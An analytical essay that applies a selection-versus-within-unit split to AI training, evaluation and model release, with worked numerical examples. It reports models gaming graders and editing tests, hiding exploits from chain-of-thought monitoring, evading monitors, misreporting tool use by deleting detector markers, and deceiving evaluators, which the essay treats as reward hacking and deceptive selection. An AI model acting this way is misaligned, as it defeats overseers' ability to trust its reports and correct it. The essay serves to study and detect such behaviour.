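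Average acceptability peaks at about 0.86 when λ is near 0.035, and it drops below its starting value when λ is less than about 0.008. We can calculate this only because we know how acceptable each output is. A developer who saw only the reward would see it rise throughout. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate such a turning point in advance, and concludes that the optimization of general-purpose AI needs a limit set on principle. The example supports the more modest precaution of measuring the target on a sample of outputs each time selection becomes stronger.

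### Reward hacking

Output 3 could be an example of *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic shift of probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy and badly on the target. (The survey defines the proxy gap as target minus proxy, the opposite sign to the one used here.) Some hacks exploit surface features that graders tend to like, such as length or flattery. Others reach the right answer through made-up reasoning, exploit a grader's blind spots, or tamper with the tests.

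When the units are completions, reward hacks contribute to the selection term. For example, developers might ask a model to repair a program and reward it if the program passes a test. One completion repairs the program, and another edits the test so that it always passes. Training doesn't change the content of the second completion, but it makes that completion more probable. A habit of thanking the user could spread in the same way if it were common in successful repairs.

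In the schools example, drilling pupils for the test was within-unit change. For any trait we can read from a model's text, however, the within-unit term is zero whatever caused the trait's average to change, so the split can't separate reward hacking from hitchhiking. A selection gradient could show that editing the test goes with higher relative fitness even among equally polite completions, but not whether the model planned the edit to raise its score.

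Selection among outputs can also produce a model that games its grader. In some completions, the model reasons about the grader, for instance that it checks only the last line, and then acts on that reasoning. If these completions earn high rewards, training makes them more probable, and it may also make similar reasoning more probable on tasks the model was not trained on. Wang and colleagues describe this as a general strategy in which the model treats its evaluator as separate from the task. Soubki and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) as showing that reward hacking can lead to broader misbehaviour.

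An agentless training process can therefore produce an agent. Nobody has to intend the model to exploit graders, and the update rule does not anticipate anything. But if the trained model works out what a new grader will reward and changes its answer accordingly, its behaviour fits the definition of gaming.

### Evidence of gaming by a model

Researchers can look for gaming by changing what a model is told about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes. Suppose that in 30% of its answers, a model writes programs that work only on the visible test cases. Researchers could tell it in half of the prompts that the visible tests decide the grade, and in the other half that hidden tests do. If the rate stays at 30% in both halves, the habit does not depend on the stated grader. If the rate is 45% when the model is told that visible tests decide the grade and 5% when it is told that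 hidden tests do, the model is responding to information about grading, which simple hitchhiking would not explain.

The researchers should not retrain the model between the two conditions, because selection could produce a new habit for each. For the same reason, they should avoid instructions that appeared in its training. Soubki and colleagues' pairs of wrong hints have a similar design, in which the hint changes but the question doesn't. The pairs show that the hint affects the answer, but they don't show gaming, because a model that treats a user's guess as evidence about arithmetic would behave the same way.

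Developers can also keep a *held-out grader*, one that plays no part in training. In the example with three outputs, a held-out grader that ignored the spurious feature would show quality falling at λ = 0.005 while the reward rose. This would reveal the gap between reward and quality but not its cause. The two graders' errors also need to differ. Wang and colleagues warn that models and graders that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots. A held-out grader also loses its independence if developers use it to choose among checkpoints.

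As with people, the most direct evidence is a record of reasoning, here the *chain of thought* that many models write before they answer. But training can select on the reasoning too. Suppose 80% of completions are honest, 16% exploit the grader and mention the exploit in the reasoning, and 4% exploit it silently. Suppose also that developers penalise mentions of exploits so heavily that the completions containing them disappear at once. If each round of training doubles the ratio of silent exploits to honest completions, then after five rounds 62% of completions will be silent exploits, and none of the reasoning will mention them.

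METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, therefore counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company does not train against the chain of thought. METR found overt cheating and concealment in OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, but was somewhat reassured that the company's monitoring could evidently catch such behaviour. If later models showed much less of it, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

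In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Gizmodo quotes the company's system card as describing a "substantial decrease." In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make its reasoning disproportionately shorter. OpenAI also said that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, although most of that evidence came from tests in which researchers told the model to try. It said that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, the lack of a stated plan to exploit a grader is now weaker evidence that the model isn't gaming it.

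### Discarding cheating runs or failing them

Once evaluators have found cheating, they still have to decide how to count it. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats three times.

| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | Change from counting them as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 70% | |
| Count as failures | 40% | −30 points, all within-unit |
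| Discard | 57% | −13 points, all selection |

Counting the cheating runs as failures keeps their shares and changes their values from 1 to 0. Discarding them sets their shares to zero and gives each of the other seven runs more weight. Either way, the success rate no longer counts cheating as success. The first rate is how often the model completed the task within the rules. The second estimates how often it would have succeeded without cheating, but only if the cheating runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the honest ones. If the model tends to cheat when it can't solve the task, that estimate will be too high.

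METR faced this choice in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains this as the time people would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can keep working.

METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It noted that the wording of the tasks and prompts could also affect the rate.

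| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite were designed to take at least 16 hours. When every run on a task is discarded, the task leaves the population and the estimate relies more on shorter tasks. This helps explain why the upper end of the interval is more than a year.

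METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. The 11.3-hour figure is still the most useful of the three for someone who needs the model to follow the rules. It may understate what the model could do if it could not cheat, because the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

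The same choice matters even more in training, where the score affects what the model does next. Suppose a model produces eight answers to one prompt. Two are honest and correct, two exploit the grader, and four are wrong. The version of GRPO in the hint experiment subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

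| Treatment of the two exploits | Push on correct answers | Push on exploits | Push on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Reward of 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Discarded before the calculation | +1.41 | None | −0.71 |

If developers discard the exploits, this update does not directly make those exploits less probable. Their share of outputs could even rise as wrong answers become less common. Giving exploits a reward of 0 makes them less probable, but only if the grader recognises them. An exploit that the grader misses is still reinforced as much as an honest solution.

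## Applying the split to whole models that are kept or discarded

Developers discard whole models as well as single answers. They may train several versions and release only one, or go back to an earlier checkpoint when a later one behaves badly. If the units are models, choosing among them is selection and retraining one of them is within-unit change. The same retraining counts as selection if the units are the model's outputs, so anyone who reports a split has to say which population it describes.

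### Filtering models and retraining them

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, each trained by a different method. Ten are *aligned*, which here means they reliably pursue what the developer intended. The developer can't observe this directly but has a test that gives the right answer for 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Nine aligned and nine misaligned models therefore pass. Each model's proxy score is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and its target score is 1 if it is aligned and 0 if it isn't. Across all 100 models, the average proxy score is 0.18 and the average target score is 0.10, so the proxy gap is 0.08.

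The developer could discard the 82 models that fail. Each of the 18 survivors then has a relative fitness of about 5.6, and half of them are aligned. The developer could instead keep all 100 models and train the failures until they pass. If a model can pass after a small change, such as learning which answers count as correct, this training may leave its aims unchanged.

| | Pass rate (proxy) | Aligned share (target) | Gap | Change in gap |
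|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 | |
| Discard the failures | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.42, all selection |
| Train the failures until they pass | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.82, all within-unit |

The gap widens in both cases, but discarding the failures makes a randomly chosen model five times as likely to be aligned. A developer who cared only about keeping the gap small would have stopped at the original 100 models, even though they are the most likely to fail the test and no more likely to be aligned than the retrained ones. The change in the target is therefore worth reporting alongside the change in the gap.

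### When training on the test is better

The last row of the table is for the case where training changes only the test result. Training could also make some of the failing models aligned, which would make the comparison closer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds for all candidates, multiplied by the pass rate of aligned models and divided by that of misaligned ones. In the original pool this is 1/9 × 90/10 = 1, or a 50% chance.

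| Use of the test | Aligned models among all candidates | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Training, no effect on aims | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Training, some effect on aims | 30% | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Training, large effect on aims | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In the bottom row, every model passes, so the test is worthless as a filter, yet the developer has a better chance of ending up with an aligned model than filtering alone would give. Training on such a test is therefore sometimes justified, depending on whether it raises the aligned share by more than it damages the test.

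Early in training, a weak model may be unable to fake the behaviour that the test looks for, so rewarding that behaviour might shape its aims. A more capable model later in training could learn to fake it instead. This difference is plausible, but the test can't confirm it, because both kinds of model would pass.

With a pass rate of 18%, a developer who filters has to pay for between five and six training runs on average to get one model that passes. A developer who can afford only one large run can't filter. They may do better to use the test on cheap trial runs, find out which training methods tend to produce aligned models, and use the best method for the large run.

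The 50% figure also assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that half of all methods work and an 80% chance that none do. On average, 10% of methods still work. If the first model that the developer trains passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has only about a 6% chance of being aligned, because the failures make it more likely that none of the methods work. Someone who saw only the passing model and its test result could not tell which of these had happened.

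### How repeated selection wears out a test

After one round of filtering, every remaining model has passed, so the test results no longer vary and the same test cannot select among them. If its errors are consistent, running it again will let the same nine misaligned models through. A second test with the same accuracy but independent errors would pass about eight of the nine aligned models and one of the nine misaligned ones, raising the aligned share to 90%.

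The damage is greater when developers build each generation from the survivors of the last. Start with 1,000 models that have passed, half of them aligned. In each round, the developer makes a new version of every model and discards the versions that fail. Suppose that:

- one in ten new versions of an aligned model turns out misaligned, and the test detects 90% of these
- new versions of a misaligned model inherit whatever let it pass, so they stay misaligned and pass again
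- aligned models always pass.

In the first round, 450 new versions are aligned, 45 are misaligned and fail, and 505 are misaligned and pass. The aligned share falls from 50% to 47.1%. After ten rounds it is about 25%, while the pass rate has risen from 95.5% in the first round to 97.6% in the tenth.

Selection accounts for most of this decline. In the first round, the selection term for alignment is −2.4 points and the within-unit term is −0.5. The developer discards only misaligned models, but all of them descend from aligned parents, because the test can't detect misaligned models with misaligned parents. Aligned parents therefore leave fewer surviving successors. A new test with independent errors and 90% accuracy would raise the aligned share from 25% to about 75% in one round.

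Developers often use test scores to decide what to try next as well as what to discard. This speeds up the search but also steers it towards the test's errors. Using scores this way usually does less damage than training directly on the test, since each decision uses only a little information from the scores.

### Private variants on a leaderboard

Selection can also determine which scores the public sees. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, much as chess organisations turn game results into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a small group of companies could privately test several versions of a model on the site and publish only their preferred version's score. One copy of its abstract identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama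 4.

The researchers found in simulations that testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. They also submitted private variants to the real leaderboard and concluded that a provider can gain an advantage even when its variants are identical. Publishing only the best score violates the statistical model's assumption that the results are an unbiased sample.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the evidence about identical models. The leaderboard's operators say that the two scores in one example, 1069 (±27) and 1054 (either +18/−22 or +22/−18), differ by no more than the expected noise. They also deny favouring large companies, saying that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. The Decoder quotes their argument that if testing helps models suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

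Overlapping intervals don't settle the matter, because a provider that publishes the highest of several scores benefits from the noise. If ±27 is a 95% interval, the standard deviation of the noise is about 14 points. The best of ten identical models would then score about 21 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 28. If each variant is a unit, these gains come from selecting on luck, and the quality of the models does not change.

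However, the noise in that example is too small to produce a gain of 100 points from ten variants. That would take a standard deviation of about 65 points, so either the simulated variants really differed or their scores were much noisier. To the extent that variants differ, the operators are right that choosing the one people like best gives users a better-liked model. The published score is still biased upwards unless it is calculated from new votes instead of the ones used to choose the variant.

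The leaderboard's April 2026 policy requires providers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release (Arena, 2026). If the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes it until it can be tested again. This guards against within-unit change between the test and the release, but confirming that the models are identical would not by itself remove the luck in a score chosen from many.

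### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that alternates between selection and within-unit change. Its units are coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the program that lets it use tools and edit files. In each round, the system chooses parents from an archive of agents, and each parent modifies its own program to produce a new agent. The system adds the new agents that can still edit code to the archive and discards the rest.

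Suppose the archive contains three agents, which solve 20%, 30% and 40% of a set of programming tasks, and they produce two, three and five new agents respectively. The parents' average score is 30%, or 33% when weighted by number of offspring, so selection contributes 3 points. If the new agents score 1 point higher than their parents on average, within-unit change contributes 1 point and the new agents average 34%. The average for the whole archive rises less, to 33.1%, because the three parents are still in it.

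Keeping weaker agents can be useful because a poor agent may have good descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that is meant to account for this. It guides its search with a measure of a whole *clade*, an agent together with its descendants.

The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine also encountered what they call objective hacking. Some agents falsely claimed to have used tools, so the developers asked the system to fix this and scored its attempts with a detector that relied on special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a high score by removing the markers without stopping the false claims. This within-unit change raised the proxy, the detector's score, but did not improve the target, accurate reporting of tool use. If the system had then favoured this agent as a parent, selection would have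 spread the change.

The developers kept the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed, so agents could not modify them. But the detector depended on something the agents could edit. A measure used for selection, including any part that runs inside the units, needs the same protection as the selection rules.

### Selection on capability and deception

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) asks what happens in the long run if AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each one's successors get. A program's fitness is the computing power allocated to its successors. Harris first derives the Price equation for ordinary genetic evolution, then replaces random mutation with a tree of programs, each with fixed probabilities of designing particular successors. No program recurs in the tree, although a successor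 may be a working copy of its parent.

Average fitness can fall in this model. Suppose half the population has a fitness of 3 but designs successors with a fitness of 1, and the other half has a fitness of 2 and designs successors like itself. The selection term for fitness is +0.1, because the fitter half gains share. The within-unit term is −1.2, because that half's successors are much less fit. Average fitness therefore falls from 2.5 to 1.4, and from then on the second lineage doubles in size relative to the first every generation.

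Harris describes this difference with the *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run, calculated as a geometric mean. In the example, it is 1 for the half that starts out fitter and 2 for the other half. A developer who judged programs only by their current scores would therefore prefer the half that leaves fewer descendants in the long run.

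Harris adds two assumptions to guarantee that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. The locked copies preserve good designs even if every other successor is worse.

He then divides fitness into contributions from genuine capability and from deceiving human evaluators. The two contributions add up, and neither trait in a program affects the other trait in its successors. Under these conditions, the population approaches the highest reachable level of both capability and deceptiveness.

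For example, suppose capability contributes up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception contributes up to 3. A program with both at their maximum has a fitness of 13, and an equally capable honest program has a fitness of 10. If both copy themselves unchanged and 1% of the population is initially deceptive, about 66% will be deceptive after 20 generations. Evaluators may see the population's average score rise on their measure even though its capability has not changed.

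Harris's result depends on the assumption that the two traits are independent. Suppose deception takes effort away from useful work, so that the best deceptive program has a capability of only 8. Its fitness is 11, so it still wins, and the population becomes more deceptive and less capable. If its capability were 6, its fitness would be 9 and the honest program would win. The result applies when nothing forces a trade-off, and whether real systems face one is an empirical question.

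Harris suggests basing fitness on objective, automated criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgment. He expects this to remove the advantage systems gain from deceiving people, but not to prevent reward hacking. Deception could still spread as a hitchhiker trait if it were common among the systems that did best on the task.

Harris shows that if the benefit to people varies smoothly with fitness and has a lower limit, the expected benefit settles at its value for the fittest programs. But even if the average benefit is high and nearly every program is good, the population may still be unsafe if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

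The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, their strategic responses to people or to each other, and the merging of code from several systems. Harris calls his conclusions provisional for these reasons. The model is most useful for showing how a rewarded trait can spread through a population even if nobody, including the people who allocate the rewards, wants it.

### Breeding small language models

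Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, tested selection on a population of very small language models. He argues that whole trained models and their lineages are the right units for evolutionary theory, and that the steps of one training run correspond to an organism's development. The Price equation also holds for model outputs, but his further predictions require units that inherit traits from parents and compete to leave successors.

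The trait in Dalla Riva's main experiment was the training recipe, specifically the fraction of the training code that kept its brackets. The code came from a textbook on Lisp, a programming language that uses many brackets. Models with a value of 0 were trained on the same code with the brackets removed. Dalla Riva evaluated each model by how much better it predicted correct code than code with shuffled brackets.

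| Fraction of code with brackets | Advantage for correct code |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.78 |

Models that did better on this evaluation were more likely to become parents, and their successors inherited their recipes with small changes. Over 25 generations, the average fraction rose from 0.47 to 0.89. In nearly every generation, the chosen parents averaged at least as high as the whole population, so the selection term was rarely negative.

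Limits on a trait can produce a trend without selection, as they did in the simulated laboratories whose replication rate could not fall below zero. They are unlikely to explain the climb here, because the population started near the middle of the range, and cutting off upward changes near the upper limit of 1 would lower the average. The climb was noisy, perhaps because a model gets more than half of the possible advantage from a fraction of only 0.1, so the differences in advantage are smaller among recipes with more brackets.

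No model in this experiment was trained with labels marking which code was correct. In an earlier version, training included labels marking code as balanced or unbalanced, and the evaluation required models to produce the same labels. Selection raised the average fraction of labelled training from 0.46 to 0.92, but the evaluation had leaked into the training. The version without labels is better evidence that selection favoured a recipe because it taught the models something about brackets.

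Dalla Riva proves that selection will not lower the trait if, with everything else in the recipe held fixed, more of the trait never makes the evaluation worse. He notes that this condition can fail, for example when extra training improves a proxy but harms performance in use. He doesn't claim that the commercial market for language models meets the theory's assumptions. Companies copy one another's methods, and what customers want keeps changing.

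### A cancelled release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was less likely than before to give up on hard tasks, but it did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope or telling users clearly what it had done. Internal tests also found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model.

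The cancelled model is no longer a candidate for release, but its lineage may continue. Developers usually make a release by further training a *base model*, the product of a long first stage of training on text. If OpenAI keeps training the same base model, many of the cancelled model's traits could reach users in a later release.

Suppose the model now in use deceives users in 2% of tasks, the cancelled model did so in 5%, and a successor trained from the cancelled model does so in 3%. If the successor replaces the model now in use, deception among released models rises from 2% to 3%. With releases as units, the whole increase comes from replacing one model with another. With lineages as units, the cancelled model's lineage survives through the successor, and the fall in its rate from 5% to 3% is within-unit change. Both descriptions are correct, but a company that published only the second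 would give users the wrong impression that deception had fallen in the models they use.

The tests that led developers to cancel a model are a poor basis for approving its successor. They probably used the results to decide what to fix, so a pass might reflect better behaviour or only better performance on those tests. New tests that developers did not use to guide the repair would help distinguish the two.

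### What a developer should log

To split a change in a population of models, a developer needs records that are easy to make at the time and often impossible to reconstruct later:

- **Every run, including the discarded ones.** The log should give each run's test results and the date and reason for discarding it. Without the failures, nobody can calculate the selection term or tell whether a model was the first to pass or the sixth. The reasons also help an investigator look for gaming.
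- **Parentage.** Each model's entry should name the checkpoint it started from, the data and grader used to train it, and any model whose outputs it learned from. Otherwise, a retrained model will look like a newcomer. If a model has several parents, the developer has to choose a rule for dividing its share among them and apply it consistently.
- **Shares.** A model's weight could be its portion of users, of computing power or of successors. Suppose one model deceives users in 1% of tasks and another in 4%. If the first has 90% of the users, the average user's rate is 1.3%. If the second is the parent of 80% of the next generation, the rate weighted by successors is 3.4%. The log should contain enough data to calculate each average that matters.
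- **An audit measure.** Developers should apply a held-out measure of the target before discarding anything. In the example with 100 candidates, a perfect audit of the 18 survivors would find that half were aligned, but it would not reveal that the original figure was 10%.

If auditing every candidate costs too much, the developer can audit all the models that pass and a random sample of those that fail, then give each sampled failure extra weight. If 20 of the 82 failures were audited, for instance, each would count as 4.1 models. Because so few of the failures are aligned models, the estimate for that group would be rough, but still better than no estimate.

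The log should also record each time someone used an audit result to keep, discard or retrain a model, because the next generation of models will then need a different audit.
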